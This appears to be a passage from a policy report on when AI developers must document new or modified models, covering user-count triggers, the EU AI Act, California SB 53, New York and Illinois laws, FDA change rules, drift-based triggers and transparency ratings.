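Nobody knows a new product's reach before launch, which is a common objection to using reach as a test. The objection is much weaker for updates, because a developer that puts a new model into an app with 50 million monthly users already knows roughly how many people will use it.

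Röttger and colleagues propose that companies with more than a minimum number of users, probably in the thousands, report their user counts to the regulator each month. They expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A second, higher threshold might be set in the millions of users for a single model, and passing it would be one factor among several in judging systemic risk. Because so little usage data is public, they suggest collecting reports for several months before finalizing either threshold. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

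User numbers are difficult to fake, and *Training Compute Thresholds* rates them as hard to circumvent. But if a rule counts each dated version of a model separately, a developer could run three slightly different versions with 800,000 users each and never reach a threshold of a million. A rule can prevent this by adding up the users of all versions released since the last documented one.

### Reach in the EU's AI Act

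Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, two of the seven criteria concern reach. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach, which is presumed once a developer has "made available" the model to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold given.

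The 10,000 figure creates a presumption about market impact, which is only one factor in the Commission's decision. Unlike the Act's compute threshold, it doesn't by itself place a model in the systemic-risk class.

The figure also counts only business users. A chatbot with 50 million individual users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption under point (f), although the Commission could consider those users under point (g). The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU.

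The words "made available" are ambiguous. If a cloud company with 10,000 European business customers adds a model to its catalogue, it has arguably made the model available to all of them that day, even if only ten ever use it. Röttger and colleagues' measure would count only the ten. The broader reading is less accurate but lets the company know the count before launch.

It is also unclear whether reach could justify designation without advanced capabilities. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact because of its reach. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes designation as an overall assessment of the criteria, including the number of business and end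 users. Since a recital can't override an article, the provider of a popular but weak model would have a reasonable case against designation.

### Deployment and revenue under SB 53

California's SB 53 sets no minimum number of users, so making a frontier model available to one outside customer counts as deploying it. The text reproduced as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so a developer can send a model to outside safety testers without first publishing a transparency report.

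Under the law, company size does determine how much the report must contain. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish what a California Assembly analysis calls a less stringent report, which covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but doesn't have to include safety results.

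Revenue is a rough measure of how widely a developer's models are used. It misses companies that give their models away, and it lags behind growth. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028, so the models it deploys in 2027 could reach a huge number of people with only the basic report. With a revenue test, a developer at least knows at the start of each year which report it will have to produce, although outsiders may not be able to check a private company's accounts.

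Using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment, so it has its own rules. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final law, the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

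Quarterly reporting can miss the entire period when only a developer's staff can use a model. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If a developer's summaries were due on February 20 and May 20, the state might first learn of such a model from the press. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines which changes require an updated disclosure between reports. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would cover the period between scheduled reports.

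User numbers are nearly useless for judging internal deployment. A few hundred employees would fall below any plausible threshold, but they may use versions with fewer safeguards, and the model may have access to the company's code and training systems. Outsiders can't see any of this. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that follow a product launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. California's system provides the confidential part of this proposal.

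### How a staged rollout delays the trigger

Suppose a developer opens a new model to 5,000 testers in January, to subscribers in March and to everyone in May. One rule requires a safety report when people outside the company first get access. Another requires it once the model has a million users in a calendar month. Under the second rule, the developer finishes each month's count on the fifth of the next month and then has 30 days to publish the report.

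| Date | Event | Rule based on first outside access | Rule based on a million monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | 5,000 testers get access | Report due | No report needed |
| March 2 | Subscribers get access, and 600,000 use the model that month | Report already public | No report needed |
| May 4 | Everyone gets access, and 20 million use the model that month | Report already public | Model passes the threshold |
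| June 5 | Developer finishes the May count | Report already public | 30 days to publish |
| July 5 | Writing period ends | Report already public | Report due |

Under the user-count rule, the safety report comes six months after the first outsiders get the model and two months after the public does. By then, about 20 million people have used it.

Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem. If the threshold is 10,000 monthly users, the model crosses it in March, the developer finishes the count on April 5, and the report is due on May 5, a day after the public launch. The remaining delay comes from waiting for the user count and then allowing time to write the report.

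A better version would count the people the developer offers the model to. If the rule required a report before a developer offered a model to more than 100,000 people, and the company had two million subscribers, the report would be due by March 2. The developer would know this as soon as it planned the March launch, and outsiders could estimate the number of subscribers from its public statements. The January trial would still go undocumented, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do.

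A trigger at first outside access avoids the need to count users, but a developer may still be able to delay it by releasing the model in stages. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that the 5,000 testers have access mainly to evaluate the model, which would move the duty to March. The argument is strong if the testers are security researchers following a test plan, and weak if they are ordinary customers using the model for their own work with a feedback button on the screen. The statute doesn't limit the number of evaluators or the length of an evaluation.

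### Research previews and small trials

There is a good case for exempting small trials. A developer that starts with a few users can find problems while they are easy to fix, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats gradual and gated release as possible responses to different levels of risk. If a trial with 50 people required a full system card, some developers would skip the trial and launch to everyone at once. A card written before the trial would also lack the trial's findings, and might describe a model that the developer changes before launch. Similarly, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Annex XIII*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

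Developers choose their own labels, so a company can call a release a preview for months while millions of people use it. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over this possibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) cites reporting that Google broke a 2023 commitment to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". A company could argue that a preview is not "significant" or not "public". CDT also warns that the temptation to skip documentation may grow, because more capable models can earn more money and each delay then costs more.

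An exemption should therefore depend on facts that the developer can't change by renaming the release. It could cover trials that last at most 60 days and have at most 1,000 invited users, no public sign-up and no payment. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but a developer can check them in advance and an auditor can check them afterwards. The 5,000-person trial above would be too large to qualify, but its developer could publish a short addendum before running it and add the trial's findings to the full card before the subscriber launch.

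Even a small trial shouldn't qualify if the model may have crossed a danger threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level. In that case, the developer should write the safety report before anyone outside gets access, except the evaluators whose results will go into it. If publishing some details would help attackers, the developer can redact them, as SB 53 allows.

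## "Substantial modification" in law

California, New York and Illinois require a report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but none of the three defines the phrase. The EU has three separate tests for changes to AI, and a developer has to work out which one applies.

### What California's phrase could mean

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The act defines 12 terms, but not "new" or "substantially modified".

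SB 53 gives no agency the power to define "substantial modification." The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations about which federal rules can substitute for California's incident-reporting rules, and the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover the phrase. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. By early December, there seemed to be no official guidance on what counts as substantial, and no published court decision or penalty that depended on the phrase's meaning.

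The lawyer therefore has to argue from the rest of the text, and the best clue is what the report must contain. The report must list the model's languages, output modalities, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. If an update makes any of this information wrong, there is a good argument that the update is substantial. For instance, adding speech output to a text-only model gives it a new output modality. The list doesn't include input modalities, so if an update lets the model accept images, the developer would have to ask whether the change affects the risk assessment.

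The act's rule for counting training compute also suggests a narrower reading of "substantial". It includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which implies that fine-tuning is a material modification. Courts often presume that legislators who use different words mean different things. By that reasoning, a modification can be material without being substantial, and a routine fine-tuning run doesn't automatically need a report.

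It is unclear whether a component change can count as a substantial modification. The act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include the tools and filters around the weights. But it also refers to combining a frontier model "with other software", which suggests that the software is separate. A developer that gives an unchanged model access to the internet might need a report under the first reading but not under the second.

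Another California law, AB 2013, defines nearly the same phrase. Passed in 2024, it requires developers to document the training data behind generative AI systems and substantial modifications to them. Its definition covers an update to a system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. This definition doesn't bind anyone applying SB 53, but a court could consult it, and it would cover many ordinary updates. SB 53 also calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes, which again favors a broad reading.

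A careful lawyer would probably advise publishing whenever an update changes something in the existing report or could change the conclusion of the risk assessment. This takes little extra work, because a system card that contains the required information satisfies the law.

### Each large developer writes its own test

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they determine when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for developers' disclosures. The statute therefore contains a general phrase, and each company writes a more specific test in its own framework.

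The company must then follow its test. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or comply with its own framework.

This arrangement favors companies that write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises a new report whenever a model gains three points on the ECI, and another promises one whenever risk "changes materially". Both release an update that gains four points, and neither publishes a report. The first company has clearly broken its own framework, but the second can argue that the risk hardly changed, and the Attorney General would have to prove otherwise. The Attorney General could also sue either company for breaking the statute directly, since a company presumably can't reduce its legal duty by describing it narrowly, but that case would depend on the undefined phrase.

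A company can also change its test for when a model needs a new report. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law doesn't define this phrase either. Loosening the test should count as material, because it changes which models the public hears about. But a company could loosen its test, release an update that would have needed a new report under the old one, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later. Outsiders can guard against this by saving dated copies of each framework.

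Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act if it fails to report on a substantially modified model.

OpenAI published its current framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It serves both as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework the company keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. The document therefore has to satisfy two laws with different tests for change.

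When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it also recommended a federal law that would require developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". Anthropic didn't define the phrase in the announcement, so a federal law that copied the proposal would leave it undefined, as SB 53 does.

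### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment replacing most of it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page lists the act's effective date as January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats California's wording on modified models without defining it.

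New York's version is stronger in two ways. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the decision, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A sentence promising a new report after any material change might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services with authority to adopt rules implementing the act, so the office could define "substantially modified" without new legislation.

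The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the phrase without defining it. The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need a framework until January 1, 2028.

The clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply from the beginning of 2027. A large developer would then have to report on substantially modified models a year before Illinois requires it to explain how it identifies them. The report would also have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state disclosure filing and whistleblower duties as starting in 2027 and the framework and audits in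 2028, but doesn't settle when the transparency reports start. This timing matters little in practice for companies that already have a California framework.

The audits matter more. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the whole section, including the clause on modified models. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation. They could therefore ask for a list of the year's updates and the reason each one did or didn't get a report. Neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent audit.

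| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "substantially modified" | None | None | None |
| Who could define it by rule | No agency | The new state office | The act gives no agency a general power to make rules |
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Required outside check of the decision | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 |
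| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, has a clearer test. Certain duties would not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the model's capabilities or risks and those of a model it had already evaluated. "Material" is still a matter of judgement, but the bill specifies the baseline and what to compare. The developer would also make the decision before release, when it can still run tests. The test's weakness is that a developer that doesn't look hard for differences may honestly foresee none.

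### Three EU tests that are easy to confuse

The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" in Article 3(23), but for a different purpose. It covers AI systems, such as finished products, and matters mainly for high-risk ones like software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

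Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and its first assessment covers monthly retraining within stated limits on accuracy and bias. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the company later adapts the tool to decide which employees to promote, and the first assessment did not plan for this, the intended purpose has changed and the tool needs a new assessment. These rules do not determine whether the company that made the underlying language model must document its next version.

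The European Commission's guidelines set another test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality ...". The Commission uses the one-third compute rule as an indicator of such a change. Because the rule measures compute rather than the effect of the modification, it misses dangerous changes that need little compute, such as removing a model's refusals. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission has some room to consider the effect, but most companies will rely on the compute threshold.

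When the original developer modifies a model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, even if it has a new name. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run and includes all later training by or for the same provider, before and after release.

The rule can group very different products together. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, which is consistent with OpenAI having built both from one pretraining run but doesn't prove it. If so, the guidelines would treat them as one model despite the large gap in their abilities.

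The rule is sensible because, without it, each fine-tuning run could create a new model and restart the provider's duties. Throughout the model's life, the provider must also keep its technical documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify how much a model must change before its provider has to revise the documents. If an outside company trains a model further, using 40% of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of a new model and must document it. If the original developer runs the same training, it has only the general duty to keep its existing documents current. Providers give the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, so the public may never see what changed.

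### How far the Code of Practice fills the gap

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires developers who have signed it to give the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. The report must explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

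A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives several examples:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing per answer
- people are using the model differently, or companies are building it into new kinds of systems
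- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new evidence suggests that the original risk assessment was wrong.

These examples cover the changes in a component checklist, changes to the model itself, and events that the developer didn't cause. If researchers found that a common test greatly underestimated models' skill at hacking, a signatory that had relied on that test might need a new report for a model it hadn't changed.

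The deadline for updating a Model Report depends on what prompted the update. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must complete the risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" from learning of the problem. After confirming an update, the developer has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. A new model's report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can accept an interim report and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one.

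The Code also requires a signatory to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. The signatory doesn't have to do this if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

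The six-month rule limits how much small updates can add up to between reports. If a developer releases a minor update every month and judges each one immaterial, the model could improve by about seven ECI points before the next report, at the recent pace of 14 points a year. That is more than twice a three-point trigger, but the developer can't increase it by splitting updates into smaller ones.

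However, the rule may miss cheaper models. GPT-5.5 Instant might not be among OpenAI's most capable models, although OpenAI treated it as High capability in two risk areas. If it isn't, a material change to it would still require an update, but the six-month deadline wouldn't apply, so a change that OpenAI wrongly judged immaterial could be missed.

To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, a developer compares its model with a reference model that it knows well, usually one whose Model Report the AI Office already has. The Code sets three conditions, which the developer applies separately to each systemic risk. First, the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.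 Third, the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities, safeguards or other features that would foreseeably increase the risk.

A model must meet all three conditions. A small model that scores lower on every benchmark would still fail the third if it had weaker filters. The test works best for smaller versions of a documented model and for modest updates, where a full new report would add little. METR (2025) offers an example safety framework, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on similarly safe models. It mixes sample wording with placeholders, so a company still has to choose its own reference models and benchmarks.

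The Code leaves three large gaps. First, signing is voluntary, though developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Second, its Model Reports cover only models with systemic risk. Third, the full report goes to the AI Office, not the public. Signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can skip it for a similarly safe model. When no summary appears, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the developer updated its report privately, qualified for an exception, or breached the Code.

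In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. By early December, no fine for a missing Model Report update appeared to be public.

### What medical-device regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same problem for decades. Many medical devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under federal regulations, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. That standard is about as vague as California's, but the FDA has published guidance on how to apply it.

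The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns the standard into a series of questions. In simplified form, a manufacturer asks:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it doesn't need a new submission.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, it doesn't need one either.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the existing device doesn't control effectively, or require a new or altered control for such a risk? If so, it probably needs a new submission.
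4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, it probably needs one.

If the answers indicate that no new submission is needed, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and keeps it on file for FDA inspectors to see on request. It compares the changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, which is the equivalent of an AI model's last documented release. It considers the changes both individually and together. The manufacturer makes an initial judgement before testing the change and reconsiders if the results are unexpected.

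The FDA also lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A predetermined change control plan describes the expected changes, how they will be tested, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, under Article 3(23), changes planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

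Much of this would carry over to AI models. A regulator could publish a short list of questions and require developers to keep a written reason for each update that didn't get a report. Under the second question, a developer that withdraws a faulty update and restores the documented version shouldn't need to write anything new. Copying the first question is riskier. "Only cybersecurity" would need a narrow definition, because a change to a model's security filter may also affect which dangerous requests it refuses.

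Change plans could also work for AI models. A developer might state in its system card that it expects to retrain the model every month, and that each new version will refuse at least 97% of a fixed set of dangerous requests and gain no more than three ECI points over the documented model. A version that refuses 98% and gains two points would need only a log entry, while one that refuses 95% would fall outside the plan and need an addendum. California's law already allows this, because large developers write their own criteria for substantial modification.

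The comparison has limits, though. A device that detects strokes on brain scans has one intended use, and its manufacturer can measure how often it is right. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of things, so its intended use doesn't narrow down what to test. Retraining a stroke detector on more scans is also unlikely to teach it anything except how to detect strokes, whereas developers often train language models in the hope of new abilities, which they can't fully list in advance. A change plan therefore suits routine maintenance but not a major round of reinforcement learning.

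The FDA can also refuse to clear a device, and it must approve a change plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the three state laws, a developer only has to publish a report and doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model. If developers write change plans that nobody reviews, they can set the limits so loosely that almost every update falls within them. An Illinois auditor could point this out from 2028, but couldn't reject a plan.

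### A vague standard or a number

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as "no more than 65 miles per hour", which settle most of the answer in advance, and standards, such as "drive safely", which leave it to whoever judges the case afterwards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

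Developers update models often, so they would often have to decide whether a change is substantial. Suppose a standard that requires judging each change takes 40 hours of staff time to apply, and a rule that compares two benchmark scores with a threshold takes 4. A company with 30 updates a year would spend 1,200 hours applying the standard or 120 applying the rule. It could also plan its launches around the rule, because it would know the answer as soon as it had the scores.

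The case for a standard such as "substantially modified" is that AI changes too quickly for a numerical threshold to stay useful. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as a starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Benchmarks become outdated, but the standard can still apply to agents that work for days without supervision, which few legislators had in mind a few years ago.

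A standard can also cover harmful changes that fall below a numerical threshold. Suppose an update doesn't improve a model's general ability but lowers its refusal rate for requests for help with biological weapons from 99% to 90%, so the share it answers rises from 1% to 10%. A rule based on the ECI wouldn't require a report, but hardly anyone could call the change insubstantial. A standard is also harder to game. A company facing a three-point rule can aim for an increase of 2.9 points, but a court applying a standard can consider the combined effect of several small updates.

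This advantage depends on someone outside the company applying the standard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify what they claim. For modified models, that verification is mostly missing. The company decides whether an update is substantial, and California has no routine process for reviewing decisions not to publish. A company that wants to avoid a report can therefore interpret "substantial" narrowly.

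A regulator could presume that a gain of three ECI points makes a model substantially modified unless the developer shows otherwise. The EU uses its compute threshold in much the same way. Companies would get a quick answer in the clearest cases, and the general standard would still apply to smaller gains, so a model with weaker refusals would still be covered. The number shouldn't be in the statute, because a legislature is slow to replace a benchmark that has stopped working. New York's new office is best placed to try this because it can adopt and revise rules.

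California may eventually gain a similar power. Recommendations that Governor Newsom announced on November 18, 2026 would let the state set baseline standards, order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors. The proposals don't define substantial modification, but the state could add a definition to its baseline standards. Newsom has also ordered agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other on a state registry of AI auditors. Those assessors could review companies' decisions about updates if lawmakers gave them the job. The recommendations aren't yet law, and each large developer in California still applies the definition it wrote for itself.

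## Combining tests and checking them from outside

Component tests and capability tests each miss changes that the other catches. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed using both, plus a third test for behavioural changes that the other two might miss.

### Three triggers and what follows from each

Under the proposal, a capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives the system a new dangerous ability. The developer must then evaluate the model again in full. A drift trigger applies when the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, and the developer must then update the documentation. A component trigger applies when the developer changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool. The developer must disclose the change in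 a log within a fixed period.

Drift is a change in how a system usually behaves, whether or not it has become more capable. To measure it, a tester sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and compares the answers. Some comparisons are counts, such as how often the system returns valid data in the format that software requests. For ordinary text, the tester can use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tester then calculates the average distance between the old and new answers.

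Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so there will be some distance even between two runs of the same version. The tester therefore compares the old version with itself first. If ten of these comparisons give distances between 0.02 and 0.03, a threshold of 0.04 should rarely cause a false alarm.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a documented chatbot to give shorter answers and rewrites its system prompt to match. The developer has set its capability trigger at a three-point gain on the ECI or a drop of two percentage points in the refusal rate for dangerous requests.

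| Trigger | Result | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The ECI score rises by 1 point, refusals fall from 97% to 96.5%, and no new dangerous ability appears | None |
| Drift | The average distance is 0.08, twice the limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The system prompt is different | Log the change |

When the developer looks into the drift, it finds that the chatbot now advises people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor 55% of the time, down from 80%. The benchmarks and the refusal test don't cover this. Without the drift trigger, the public would have seen only a log entry about a new system prompt. If refusals had fallen to 90%, the capability trigger would have applied too, and the developer would have had to repeat the full evaluation.

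Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative. They don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much, and they expect developers to resist fixed numbers. They also warn that developers may tune a model to the chosen prompts while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders test the model with secret ones, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

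The component trigger is the weakest part of the proposal because some changes need more than a log entry. Under this trigger, Codex's internet access might have required only a log entry, even though it made one of OpenAI's published results out of date. Tying new tests to the published evidence, as Srivastava suggests, would fix this.

The capability trigger has a different problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a rule applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. The remedy for Google's circular wording, running a short, fixed set of tests on every version, would also help here if a regulator chose the tests.

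### Matching the document to the change

The three duties correspond roughly to three sizes of document. A developer can choose among them by asking how much of the existing system card is still accurate.

| Document | When to use it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The published results still hold | The date, the version, what changed, and why no new tests were necessary |
| Addendum | Some results no longer hold | New results for whatever changed, and a list of the old results that still apply |
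| Full report | The card's main conclusions may no longer hold | A new assessment of the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards |

Suppose a full report takes 400 hours of staff time, an addendum takes 40 and a log entry takes 1. A developer makes 30 updates in a year, of which 2 are major, 6 are moderate and 22 are minor. Writing a full report for each major update, an addendum for each moderate one and a log entry for each minor one would take 1,062 hours. Full reports for all 30 would take 12,000 hours. Full reports for the major updates alone would take 800 hours, so documenting the other 28 adds only 262.

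A reader of a system card with five addenda may not be able to tell which results are current. A developer could avoid this by merging the updates into a new edition of the card after every third addendum, even if no single update was large enough to need a full report.

### How raters choose what to score

Organisations that rate AI companies also have to decide which releases to assess. The best-documented example is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. It covered one flagship model per company as of May 2025, chosen for the resources the company had spent on it, its capabilities and its impact on society. Seven companies chose their own flagship in consultation with the researchers and submitted reports on it. The researchers gathered the information themselves for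 the other six.

One indicator is close to a documentation trigger. A company gets the point only if it tests the model's risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model. Only four of the 13 companies earned the point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

OpenAI's flagship was o3, so the company could earn this point even though it had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. Choosing one model per company keeps the work manageable but can miss smaller models, specialised models and updates. Some entries were also whole families, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which makes it harder to tell whether every model in the family had a report.

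The index can also miss a model because of its release date. Wan and colleagues published their results in December 2025, seven months after the cut-off, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in between. If a company releases two flagships between editions, the index may never include a score for the earlier one.

The index does give credit for documenting updates, but the point for publishing a changelog is easy to earn. All 13 companies earned it, including six that had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs record new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how existing models behave.

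Other ratings are less closely tied to individual releases. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel grades nine companies in six areas twice a year. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, and that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. An earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used 35 indicators, including six on risk assessment and ten on sharing information, so one missing report might hardly change a company's grade.

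The index does seem to detect when a company weakens its general promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the summer 2026 edition found that the largest companies had loosened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful.

SaferAI's ratings, which Stelling and colleagues describe, cover only companies' published safety frameworks. The raters check each framework against 65 criteria and mark down phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company decide later what it has to do. They also criticise companies for weakening a framework without publishing a record of the changes and the reasons for them. They acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its framework. For example, a company could promise a report for every major release, skip one, and keep its score.

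Raters could close much of this gap by scoring the flagship and two other releases picked at random from the company's release notes. The company wouldn't know which releases raters would check, so it would have a reason to document all of them. This would work less well for companies that leave updates out of their release notes.

### What outsiders can verify

When California reviews its definitions, it has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition is met. Outsiders also need to be able to verify whether a release requires documentation. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how far companies make this possible. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users but that the company doesn't publicly tie to a named version and a date.

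The scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that sell access to their own models. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility, and whether outsiders can monitor the models. One person scored all nine companies, using only public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. This is a weaker check than having two people score independently, as Wan and colleagues did, and nobody has measured how often a second rater would have agreed. But the evidence for each score is public, so readers can check it themselves.

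On average, the companies earned 44% of the available points. The individual answers are more useful than the totals.

| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models names that identify the version | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to request a fixed version | 5 |
| Says which version a general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
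| Lets an outsider match the model it serves to its evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic is the company that names the version it evaluated, and even it meets the standard only in part. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

GPT-5 shows why the exact name matters. OpenAI's system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. If an outsider runs the same tests and gets a lower refusal rate, they can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or had tested a different version.

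General names are even less reliable. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive documented releases, so software that kept requesting that name got a series of different models. DeepSeek at least published the changes, so a careful customer could have followed them.

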